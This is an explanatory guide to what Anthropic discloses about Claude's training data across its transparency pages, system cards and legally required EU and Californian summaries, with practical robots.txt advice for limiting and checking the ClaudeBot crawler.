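# Anthropic's disclosures on training data and the ClaudeBot web crawler

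## What Anthropic publishes about its training data

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Claude models learn their abilities from a very large body of text and images, called training data. Anthropic does not release this data, but it describes it in six main kinds of document, some published voluntarily and some required by law. Website owners read these documents to learn how to keep their pages out of the training data, and authors read them to learn whether their work is already in it.

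### How a web page becomes training data

Anthropic collects training material from the web with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches pages and follows their links to find more. Each time the crawler requests a page, it identifies itself to the website as ClaudeBot. This name is its user agent. Anthropic says in its notice on model training that ClaudeBot collects content anyone online could open freely, such as ordinary websites, shared documents, code and images.

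Anthropic then filters the data it has gathered. It removes repeated portions (deduplication) and converts the rest into tokens, short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. According to the notice, this preparation can also make a finished model less likely to reproduce passages from its training data.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the most likely next token, and picks up grammar and basic facts in the process. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. The model writes several answers to one prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and the ratings guide further training. Anthropic also trains the model on prepared examples of good answers and on a set of written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Anthropic generates some of the data with AI models rather than collecting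 it from websites.

Anthropic may reuse material for newer models, so a page that ClaudeBot fetched in 2024 can still contribute to a 2026 model. Pages can also enter the training data without ClaudeBot, because Anthropic buys datasets, obtains others by agreement and uses some that third parties have made openly available. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl among these datasets. Common Crawl is a nonprofit's public archive of web pages and has its own crawler, CCBot.

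### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Website owners customarily use robots.txt, a plain text file in a site's top-level directory, to tell crawlers to stay away. Each group of rules in the file names a user agent, or uses an asterisk for every crawler that no other group names, and then lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. A compliant crawler reads the file before it requests anything else. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the file covers a single host, so a shop or blog on its own subdomain needs a separate one. If a host has no such file, crawlers may fetch everything on it.

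Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed the robots.txt convention in February 1994, after robots had swamped servers with rapid requests. That June, a mailing list of robot developers settled on a text that described the convention as "not enforced by anybody". The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard in September 2022, but under that standard the rules are still not a form of access control. Unlike a password or a CAPTCHA, the test a site uses to tell people from programs, robots.txt stops only crawlers whose operators choose to obey it.

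Website owners began using robots.txt to keep their sites out of AI training in 2023, when OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot. By August 2024, Rijo reports, 35.7% of the world's 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot, up from 5% at its launch. Such a block works only if the AI company honours it, so owners have to rely on the company's promises about its crawler.

### The Transparency Hub, the system cards and the help pages

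The Transparency Hub, the broadest of Anthropic's documents, is a group of web pages about the company's models, its enforcement of its own rules and its public commitments. It opened on February 27, 2025, the date on its first page of enforcement figures (Anthropic, 2025) and on the listing for Anthropic's announcement at Plushcap, an aggregator of company blog posts.

The Hub now has three parts. Its front page holds the model reports, which are summary tables, one for each Claude model. Anthropic (2026) describes them as condensed versions of its longer technical assessments. Each table has a "Training Data" row that lists broad kinds of source and a few cleaning methods. "System Trust and Reporting" (called "Platform Security" at launch) covers user conduct and has little to do with training. Anthropic (2026) reports there that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June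 2026, compared with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024.

The remaining part explains how Anthropic meets its voluntary commitments, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Its text predates the Hub's launch, since Anthropic (2024) dated one version November 19, 2024. The wording changes without much notice, so dated versions are worth comparing. In the 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its models on users' prompts or Claude's answers. In the version of July 23, 2026, Anthropic (2026) tells customers they can opt out of training in their account settings.

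Anthropic publishes a system card, a long technical document, with each new model family. The card covers capabilities, known limitations, safety tests and training, but little of it is about training data. In the table of contents of the Claude Opus 5 card, the section on training data and process starts on page 10, as do the sections on crowd workers and the usage policy.

The model training notice is for people whose names or contact details may be in the training data, whether or not they use Claude. It lists their rights to see, correct or delete such data, and the deadlines for a reply under EU and UK data protection law. Anthropic counts such disclosures as part of complying with privacy law, so the notice is not voluntary in the way the Hub is. The notice has also become more specific. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), effective December 17 of that year, listed two outside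 sources: public information on the internet, and datasets from agreements with businesses. The current version adds openly available datasets and physical texts. It also lists data from users who have opted in, sent feedback or triggered a check for rule violations, and data Anthropic generates itself.

Anthropic's separate help page for website owners lists its three robots, one each for training, users' requests and search, and gives the robots.txt lines that block or slow them. Since October 30, 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a signal against AI training that is addressed to all companies at once.

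### What EU and Californian law require

Claude is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can serve many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of such models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The AI Accountability Lab quotes this wording in *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin that collects and grades these summaries. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), people should be able to use the summaries to exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection.

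The CADE Project notes in *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* that the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and that the duty to publish has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission had released its template for providers only nine days earlier, on July 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal questions on August 24.

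*Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the template is mandatory, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for the same models, which Anthropic has signed, is voluntary. A provider filling in the template ticks a size band for each type of data. For text, the bands are under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The provider then describes its sources: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. For crawled pages, it must name the crawler, describe how it behaves, give the period of collection and summarise the most relevant domain names. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*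 (2025) calls these disclosures a "common minimal baseline".

Anthropic files a separate summary for each model or pair of closely related models. The AI Accountability Lab has found summaries for releases from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5, but not for six earlier models that it thinks need one, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the six summaries may exist but not have been found. The lab says in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that its team found Anthropic's page of summaries more or less by accident, after a long manual search.

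California's law is AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* dates its enactment to September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, with exceptions for security tools, aircraft operation and national defence. The developer must post documentation on its own website, and must do so before each new release or substantial modification. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, has twelve items. They include:

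- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when the data were collected, and when the developer first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

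Unlike the EU form, the Californian list has no entry for the names of crawlers or the domains they visited, but it does have one for the date a dataset was first used in development. California provides no template, and the statute doesn't define the "high-level summary" it asks for. Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the statute also has no compliance mechanism. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to overturn the statute, arguing among other things that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

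Anthropic published a statement under AB 2013. The law firm Goodwin described it in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (January 16, 2026) and gave its title as "Training Data Documentation Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111 (AB 2013)". The statement is a PDF, and searching for that title is probably the quickest way to find it. The Hub's commitments page lists Anthropic's public reports, from system cards to user guides, but not this statement or the EU summaries.

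Goodwin found the statement more structured than OpenAI's, with an explanation for each item, but noted that neither company identifies a single dataset. The commentator Tyler Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the statement falls short of the statute. Anthropic gives the number of data points as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 supports his complaint, since it ticks the box for more than ten trillion tokens of text. Anthropic refers readers to the system cards for the period of collection, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. Neither the statement nor that card gave the dates of first use.

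The title of Johnston's essay comes from a test in which Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, classified the whole statement as AI-generated. Being AI-generated would not make the statement inaccurate, and the missing dates are the more serious objection. Johnston concedes that the statement is longer and in many respects more detailed than those of OpenAI and xAI.

### Where Anthropic makes its promises about the crawler

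No single document contains everything that Anthropic has promised about ClaudeBot.

| Document | Basis | What it contains on the crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports on the Hub | Voluntary | Nothing in the "Training Data" rows of the autumn 2026 models |
| Commitments page of the Hub | Voluntary | Open identification of the crawler; respect for robots.txt |
| System card for Claude 4 | Voluntary | Industry-standard practice on robots.txt; no pages behind a password or CAPTCHA |
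| Model training notice | Data protection law | The same promises, with ClaudeBot named |
| Crawler help page | Voluntary | Respect for robots.txt; Crawl-delay "where appropriate"; no bypassing of CAPTCHAs |
| EU summary for Opus 5 | EU AI Act | Respect for Crawl-delay and disallow rules "where appropriate", and for paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs |
| California statement | AB 2013 | Use of a general-purpose web crawler for public content |

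Someone who reads only the Hub's tables will therefore miss the promises. The June 2025 table for Claude 4 contains just the list of sources. The system card for the same models, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes, follows that list with a paragraph on the crawler.

The wording also varies. The help page applies "where appropriate" only to Crawl-delay, a non-standard line that asks a crawler to pause between requests. Its promise to honour robots.txt has no such condition. In the summary that EU law requires, the same two words also cover disallow rules, which close a page to crawlers altogether. Anthropic does not explain when obeying a disallow rule would be inappropriate, and the difference may just be loose drafting.

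Anthropic has also changed its explanation of why it respects robots.txt. On the commitments page of August 28, 2025, Anthropic (2025) presented this as a technical measure "to respect intellectual property rights", in a sentence that dates back to the November 2024 version. Robots.txt can protect those rights only partly, because it expresses the wishes of whoever runs a website, who may not be the author of its content. A novelist, for example, cannot use it to withdraw a copy that somebody else has posted elsewhere. By July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the sentence and described robots.txt as a way for site owners to communicate their preferences, though the heading above still mentions IP rights. The EU summary still connects robots.txt with copyright. In response to a question about how the provider respects rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining, Anthropic describes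 how ClaudeBot treats robots.txt and access barriers such as paywalls.

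## How to read a model report's statement on training data

The "Training Data" row of a model report is only a few sentences long and contains no names or quantities. Anthropic added the line on cleaning methods only in April 2026. The wording differs from model to model, and a new phrase can reflect a change in the data or only in the phrasing. It helps to compare the row with the system card, the model training notice and the EU summary.

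### What changed between Claude 4 and the 5.5 models

Haiku is the smallest Claude model, Sonnet is larger, and Opus is larger still. Fable and Mythos are two versions of another model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic described each new model's training data in nearly the same sentence. It rewrote that sentence in April 2026 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and changed it again in July for Opus 5.

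| Model report | Public web | Third parties | Contractors | Users | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (June 2025) | "on the Internet as of March 2025" | "non-public data from third parties" | "data-labeling services and paid contractors" | Users who "have opted in" | "data we generated internally" |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | "from the Internet" | "public and private datasets" | No mention | No mention | "generated by other models" |
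| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | "from online sources" | "public and private datasets" | No mention | "user data" | "generated by other models" |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | "from the internet" | "public and private datasets" | No mention | "may also include" feedback, bug reports and permitted data | One example of "other sources" |
| Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | "from the internet" | "public and private datasets" | No mention | Feedback, bug reports and permitted data | One example of "other sources" |

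Some of these changes are probably only differences in wording. For Opus 5, Anthropic described the source of the same data as "online sources" on the Hub and "the internet" in the system card. The phrase "such as" in the two newest rows matters more because it makes synthetic data one example of "other sources", so readers can no longer assume the list is complete.

### The public web and the crawler paragraph

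A page that anyone can open is "publicly available" even if its text is under copyright and its owner hasn't licensed it to anyone.

On the Hub, only the row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, mentions the crawler and robots.txt. Its absence from the other rows is no sign that Anthropic has withdrawn the promise, because Anthropic has kept the crawler paragraph in its system cards. The Claude 4 card described a general-purpose crawler without naming it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 card, names the crawler as ClaudeBot, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats the paragraph. The paragraph was still in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026.

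### Licensed data, other datasets and printed texts

"Public and private datasets" covers several kinds of material that the EU form separates. For Opus 5, Anthropic names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It says it also took specialised datasets, which it doesn't identify, from GitHub and Hugging Face, two platforms where developers share code and data. It also mentions mathematical data and collections of captioned images.

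Anthropic confirms that it has commercial licences for text and images from rightsholders or their representatives. The form requires only whether such agreements exist and what type of content they cover, so Anthropic could answer fully without naming any licensors. Authors therefore can't use it to find out whether a publisher has sold Anthropic a licence. A separate entry covers private datasets from other suppliers, such as database owners and data brokers, and requires names only if they are publicly known. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" and described the data as covering "diverse domains and content types".

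Anthropic states under "other sources" that part of the training data comes from "acquired physical texts", meaning print. No row on the Hub mentions print. The training notice mentions physical texts, but as an example of third-party datasets. The court record, rather than any of these documents, shows how Anthropic acquired its books.

### Contractors' work

The reference to paid contractors disappeared from the Hub's rows in April 2026, but the work continued. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes workers, hired through data work platforms, who help improve its models by choosing the best of several answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The EU summary for the same model lists "preference data", the record of such choices, as part of the training material. Readers now have to look for contractors' work under other headings, and could wrongly conclude from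 the Hub's rows that Anthropic no longer uses it.

### User data and the 2025 change of terms

Anthropic stated that it had not trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on any prompts or outputs from users or customers. Three months later, its list of training data for Claude 4 included data from users who had opted in. On August 28, 2025, it announced new terms for its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), under which users choose whether Anthropic may train on their new chats and coding sessions. Business customers have separate terms.

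Anthropic states in its training notice that it may train on user data with the user's permission. It may also train on chats and coding sessions when a user rates an answer or reports a bug, and on inputs and outputs flagged for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude.

The notice presents these as alternatives, so a user who has refused permission can still contribute a chat by rating an answer. Flagged content is the easiest route to miss, because neither the rows for the 5.5 models nor the EU summary's description of user data mentions it.

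In the EU summary, Anthropic adds that it may also train on data derived from its own employees' use of unreleased model versions.

Anthropic's wording about permission is also inconsistent. In the older rows, it refers to users who "have opted in" to training, and in the newest, to users who have "explicitly permitted" it, whereas Stanford CRFM's report on Claude 4 records "opt-out notices" in the app. These phrases suggest different defaults. Someone who clicked through a notice without changing the setting may not consider that explicit permission.

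The rows from April to June 2026 don't mention user data, but an omission from one list is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 and the other models of those months were trained without it. Anthropic left user data out of the Opus 5 system card, even though it listed user data on the Hub and answered "Yes" to both of the EU form's questions about it. The Fable 5.1 card also omits it. A model's EU summary, where one exists, is a better place to check. The Sonnet 5.5 row says the mix "may" include user data, so a reader cannot tell whether it does.

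### Synthetic data

The phrase "generated by other models" does not specify whose models they were. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists large language models, vision-language models (which handle both images and text) and speech-to-text models. Some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. The EU form asks for the names of general-purpose models that are on the market, but Anthropic gives only the types, so a reader cannot tell whether another company's model contributed.

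The speech-to-text models matter to podcasters and broadcasters because they turn recordings into transcripts, which count as text. Anthropic marks audio and video as "Not applicable" in the same summary, so the training data should contain no recordings, but it could contain transcripts of them. Anthropic doesn't identify any recordings it transcribed.

### How much data, and in which languages

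Anthropic ticks the highest size band on the EU form for both the text and the images in Opus 5's training data. For images, that band is more than one billion. The highest bands have no upper limit, so the answer would be the same for 11 trillion tokens of text as for 100 trillion. The form also allows providers to leave continually changing datasets out of the estimate.

The text includes software code, mathematical data, synthetic text and prose in many languages. The images include photographs, computer graphics, and pictures from web pages with their surrounding text. Anthropic names English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of lower-volume languages. It gives no proportions, so a Breton publisher can tell that the data includes Breton, but not how much.

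### Which date answers which question

Anthropic uses two cutoff dates. A model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable up to its knowledge cutoff. The training data cutoff is the end date of the broader range of data used in training. *The next generation of Claude Models* gives Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Anthropic trained it on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January. This gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens.

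The EU form includes a third date, the latest on which the provider acquired or collected training data. This date can be later than a model's cutoffs, as it is for Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026. *Claude Opus 5*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives May 2026 for both cutoffs. In the EU summary, Anthropic states that it acquired some of the data up to July 2026 and that ClaudeBot collected data from March 2024 to July 2026.

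Suppose a blogger posted a recipe in April 2026, before the May cutoff, and ClaudeBot fetched it in late June. If the cutoffs refer to publication dates, both statements can be true and the recipe can be in Opus 5. Some of the July data may also be material from the end of training, such as ratings or synthetic text, which would add little knowledge of recent events. Anthropic does not explain the difference. July is therefore the relevant date for a website owner who wants to know whether ClaudeBot could have fetched a page in time for Opus 5, and May is the relevant date for someone who wants to know how current the model's answers are.

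Anthropic has sometimes changed these dates after release. In June 2025, it gave March 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude 4 and described its knowledge as reliable up to then. The current table gives March 2025 as the training data cutoff and January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is reliable.

Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* adds to the confusion. It gives one date per model, which it calls a "knowledge cutoff" but describes as the date up to which Anthropic trained the model. The June 2026 version compares with the other sources as follows.

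| Model | Hub: knowledge cutoff | Documentation: reliable knowledge | Documentation: training data | Help page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

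For Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the date on the help page matches the training data cutoff in the documentation. For Sonnet 4.6, it matches the reliable-knowledge date in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*. The Hub gives an earlier date for Sonnet 4.6 than either page. At least one of Anthropic's pages on Sonnet 4.6 must be wrong or out of date.

The "as of" dates in the older "Training Data" rows are also unreliable, because they don't always match the training data cutoff. The row for Sonnet 4.5 lists July 2025, which is the training data cutoff. The row for Opus 4.6 lists May 2025, but Anthropic's documentation lists the training data cutoff as August. The documentation is the best place to start, since it lists the two dates separately.

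The tables for the newest models have no cutoff row. On the Hub page of October 2, 2026, Anthropic gives no cutoff for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 or the older Mythos Preview, though it still gives one for Opus 5. The tables for the 5.5 models also lack the earlier rows on computing hardware and on where customers can use the model, so Anthropic may simply have shortened the format.

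The cutoff dates are available elsewhere. The Fable 5.1 system card gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same date for Fable 5.2 and all three 5.5 models. The overview refers readers to the Transparency Hub for each model's reliable-knowledge and training data cutoffs, but the October tables for the 5.5 models contained neither.

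### How outside assessors have scored the disclosures

In its December 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic one point or zero on each question. For each score, it published Anthropic's information, its own reason for the score, and an invented example of an answer that would earn the point. Anthropic earned three points on the first 20 questions, which concern data. It earned them for describing how it acquires data, naming its crawler and the way to opt out, and telling users about training on their data.

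Anthropic earned no points for its main public datasets, its licensors or the size of the data. It replied that this information was proprietary and was withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. On licensed data, it added that naming the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Stanford CRFM would have given a point on payments to licensors if contracts had forbidden disclosure, but Anthropic did not claim that they did.

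Anthropic lost some of the points because its wording was imprecise. It had disclosed that it used cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification. Stanford CRFM gave no point for this because "including" leaves it unclear whether there were other methods, and "cleaning" and "filtering" can each cover many different steps. Anthropic still uses almost the same sentence in the rows for the 5.5 models.

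The competitive argument for withholding is reasonable for some of this information, since a rival could learn a good deal from the exact proportions of a data mix or the settings of a filter. It is weaker for the rough size of the data, which Anthropic declined to give Stanford CRFM for Claude 4 but later published for Opus 5 under EU law. The newer answers would probably still not earn the points, because Stanford CRFM asks for the size to one significant figure and the five largest public datasets by volume, and Anthropic gives only an open-ended range and the name of one dataset.

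The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) assessed the Opus 5 summary on August 4, 2026. AIAL scores each part of a summary on six measures. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. AIAL gave the summary 56.45% for transparency (grade C) and 48.92% for usefulness (grade D+) (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

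The percentages are less exact than they look. Anthropic names no dataset in the part on private datasets, but that part scores 100% for usefulness because AIAL treated accessibility as not applicable there and gave full marks for comprehension. It scores only 34.69% for transparency. AIAL's written comments are a better guide. In them, AIAL faults Anthropic for describing no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl, and for not listing the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data.

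AIAL gives its lowest usefulness score, 24.1%, to the part on crawled data. It accepts Anthropic's description of the crawler but finds too little detail on what the crawler collected. The Commission's template supports this complaint, since its field for the most relevant domain names calls for large providers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Such a list could be very long, but a website owner could search it.

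In that field, Anthropic lists types of site instead of naming sites: technical documentation, open-source software, text-based reference works, document sharing and mathematics. The only parts of domain names it gives are the endings .com, .org and .net, though it also mentions sites from various countries. It does not explain in the summary why it left out the names. The owner of a mathematics site can learn that Anthropic used sites of that type, but not whether it used theirs.

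## How a website owner can limit ClaudeBot and check that it complies

Website owners can limit what ClaudeBot fetches from now on and check their server logs to see whether it complies, even if they can't tell whether their older pages are in the training data.

### Choosing which robots to admit

Anthropic runs three robots, and an owner can block each one separately. Anthropic describes the effects as follows.

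| Robot | Purpose | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Collects pages for possible use in training | Signals that the site's future material should stay out of the training datasets |
| Claude-User | Fetches pages in response to a user's question | Claude cannot retrieve the page for that user, which may make the site less visible |
| Claude-SearchBot | Crawls the web to improve search results | The site may appear less often, or less accurately, in those results |

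An owner who objects only to training can block ClaudeBot and admit the other two.

Blocking Google's crawler can also affect Claude. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) states that Claude uses the Brave search engine and that a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave. Anthropic also hosts browsers that Claude operates to complete tasks for users. They identify themselves as Claude-Agent, and Anthropic describes them on a separate help page.

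### Writing the robots.txt lines

Two lines block ClaudeBot from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every path. To block only a forum, the owner would write `/forum/` instead. The same lines work for the other two robots if the owner changes the name. Anthropic asks owners to add the lines on every subdomain.

A group of rules for ClaudeBot replaces the general group marked with an asterisk. If a site closes `/drafts/` to all crawlers and the owner later adds a group that closes only `/forum/` to ClaudeBot, ClaudeBot may fetch the drafts unless the owner repeats the `/drafts/` rule in the new group.

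Some website owners don't know about robots.txt or can't edit it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of the file. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it does, but most did not trust AI companies to respect it.

### Slowing the crawler down

An owner who will accept ClaudeBot but not heavy traffic can ask it to wait between requests:

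```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Crawl-delay: 1
```

The Crawl-delay value is in seconds. A delay of one second allows at most 86,400 requests a day, and a delay of ten seconds allows 8,640. Because Anthropic promises to respect Crawl-delay only "where appropriate", the owner should check the logs to see whether ClaudeBot follows it.

The best-documented complaint about ClaudeBot's speed came from iFixit, a website of repair guides. In July 2024, 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit’s Website a Million Times in a Day* reported nearly a million requests in 24 hours, an average of about 700 a minute. iFixit's server logs recorded thousands of requests a minute for several hours. With a one-second delay between requests, a million requests would have taken more than eleven days.

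Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, complained that Anthropic was taking the site's content without paying for it and was tying up its engineers. iFixit's terms of use prohibited AI training without written permission, but its robots.txt did not block ClaudeBot until the week of the complaint. When 404 Media asked Anthropic about the traffic, the company sent a post stating that its crawling "should not be intrusive or disruptive" and that opting out required a change to robots.txt.

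The case is therefore no evidence that ClaudeBot disobeyed robots.txt, but it does suggest that a ban in a site's terms of use won't stop the crawler and that Anthropic's own speed limits did not prevent a heavy load. Other companies' crawlers have done the same or worse. 404 Media also reported that OpenAI's training bot made 3 million requests to one site in a day.

A delay between requests protects the server more than the content. iFixit has millions of pages, and a crawler making one request a second could still copy two million of them in just over three weeks.

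### The shared signal against AI training

The shared signal that Anthropic has recognised since October 30, 2026 is an extra group of rules in robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces this example from the specification:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name on the first line is a "policy token", which stands for a use of the content, not a crawler. Here `Disallow` means the owner objects to training on the pages, and `Allow` means the owner accepts it. As elsewhere in robots.txt, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so the owner allows training on the press kit but not on the rest of the site.

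The token does not stop crawlers from fetching pages. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes the specification as saying that the token "is not a directive for crawling behavior". A crawler that collects pages only for training may skip those it cannot use, but it doesn't have to. An owner who wants to keep ClaudeBot off the server still needs to block it by name.

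*One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) defines training as using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Reading a page to answer a user's question does not count, nor does training a model that only classifies or ranks things.

A `User-agent: *` group in robots.txt never matches the token, so a site that has blocked every crawler for years has still expressed no preference about training. This could matter if a company gets a copy of the site from someone else, because the owner has only refused crawling.

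#### Its place in the IETF's work

Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification on October 30 to the AI Preferences working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing. The IETF receives more than 1,000 such drafts a year (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kelley's draft will lapse on May 3, 2027 unless he revises it.

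The working group has adopted two other drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses that an owner can permit or refuse, and Kelley's draft borrows its definition of training. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a different line for robots.txt, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Software that does not recognise this line may ignore it, as Google's robots.txt parser does with unfamiliar lines, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). Kelley's token uses only existing kinds of line, and Cooper sees this as its main advantage because many crawlers can already read it.

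The group's charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* set August 2026 as the target for sending both adopted drafts for approval. In November, participants were still debating some of the wording. The charter excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training, so even a finished standard would not give website owners a way to check that a company complied.

#### When each company will follow it

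The companies have different timetables, and they fit the token into their existing controls in different ways.

| Company | Start | Relation to its existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 30, 2026, with a gradual rollout | A rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing crawler controls still apply |
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Owners control use in AI answers separately |
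| Google | Early 2027 | Also counts as a block on Google-Extended, unless the file names Google-Extended |

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* that Meta has welcomed the idea but made no commitment.

Under Google's interpretation, a site that uses the shared token to refuse training may also disappear from grounded answers in Gemini Apps. This is because Google-Extended, a name in robots.txt, controls both the training of Gemini models and grounding, in which Gemini draws on web pages as it answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended remain eligible for those answers. But allowing it also permits training, and Sasson found no option in Google's documentation that separates training from grounding.

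OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", which TechRadar thinks sounds narrower than the draft's definition. OpenAI has not said which it would follow if the token conflicts with a rule for its own crawler, GPTBot.

Accounts of Anthropic's progress differ slightly. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic "has already started implementing support", which Rijo took to mean that the signal was not yet live. Anthropic's help page says it has begun to recognise the signal and is extending support across its services. The page gives no completion date and warns that Anthropic's interpretation of the signal may change. For now, naming ClaudeBot is the safer way to block it.

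#### Why a line naming ClaudeBot overrides it

Anthropic treats a rule that names ClaudeBot as more specific than the general signal, so it follows the ClaudeBot rule for any path where the two conflict. If the file does not mention ClaudeBot, Anthropic follows the signal.

This could affect owners who named ClaudeBot only to slow it down, because their file mentions ClaudeBot but sets no path rules for it. It is unclear from Anthropic's explanation whether the general signal would still apply. An owner who wants to refuse training can avoid the problem by writing `Disallow: /` in both groups.

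### A sample file

Suppose the owner of a bicycle-repair site wants to appear in search engines and in Claude's answers, but does not want anyone to train on the repair guides. Anthropic may train on the press kit, and nobody should crawl the drafts. The file could read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

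User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The file doesn't name Claude-User or Claude-SearchBot, so the asterisk group applies to both. If all the companies keep their promises, the results are:

| Page | Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot | ClaudeBot | Training by Anthropic | Training by others that follow the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/guides/brakes` | May fetch | May not fetch | Refused | Refused |
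| `/press-kit/logo` | May fetch | May fetch, with ten seconds between requests | Accepted | Refused |
| `/drafts/gears` | May not fetch | May not fetch | Refused | Refused |

The general signal disallows training on the press kit, but the ClaudeBot group allows that path, so Anthropic follows the ClaudeBot rule instead of the general signal. If the owner deleted the whole ClaudeBot group, the general signal would apply, and Anthropic would have to leave the press kit out of training. ClaudeBot could still fetch the guides, because the asterisk group blocks only the drafts.

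The CCBot group blocks Common Crawl, whose archive is one of the sources Anthropic lists. The file would also remove the site from Gemini's grounded answers once Google supports the token.

### Checking visitors and writing to Anthropic

A web server's log normally records the IP address, time, page and user agent of each request. The owner can search the log for "ClaudeBot", but any program can use that name, so the owner should also compare the IP address with the list that Anthropic links from its help page. In 2025, Liu and colleagues recorded no published addresses for ClaudeBot, so older guides may say that this check is impossible.

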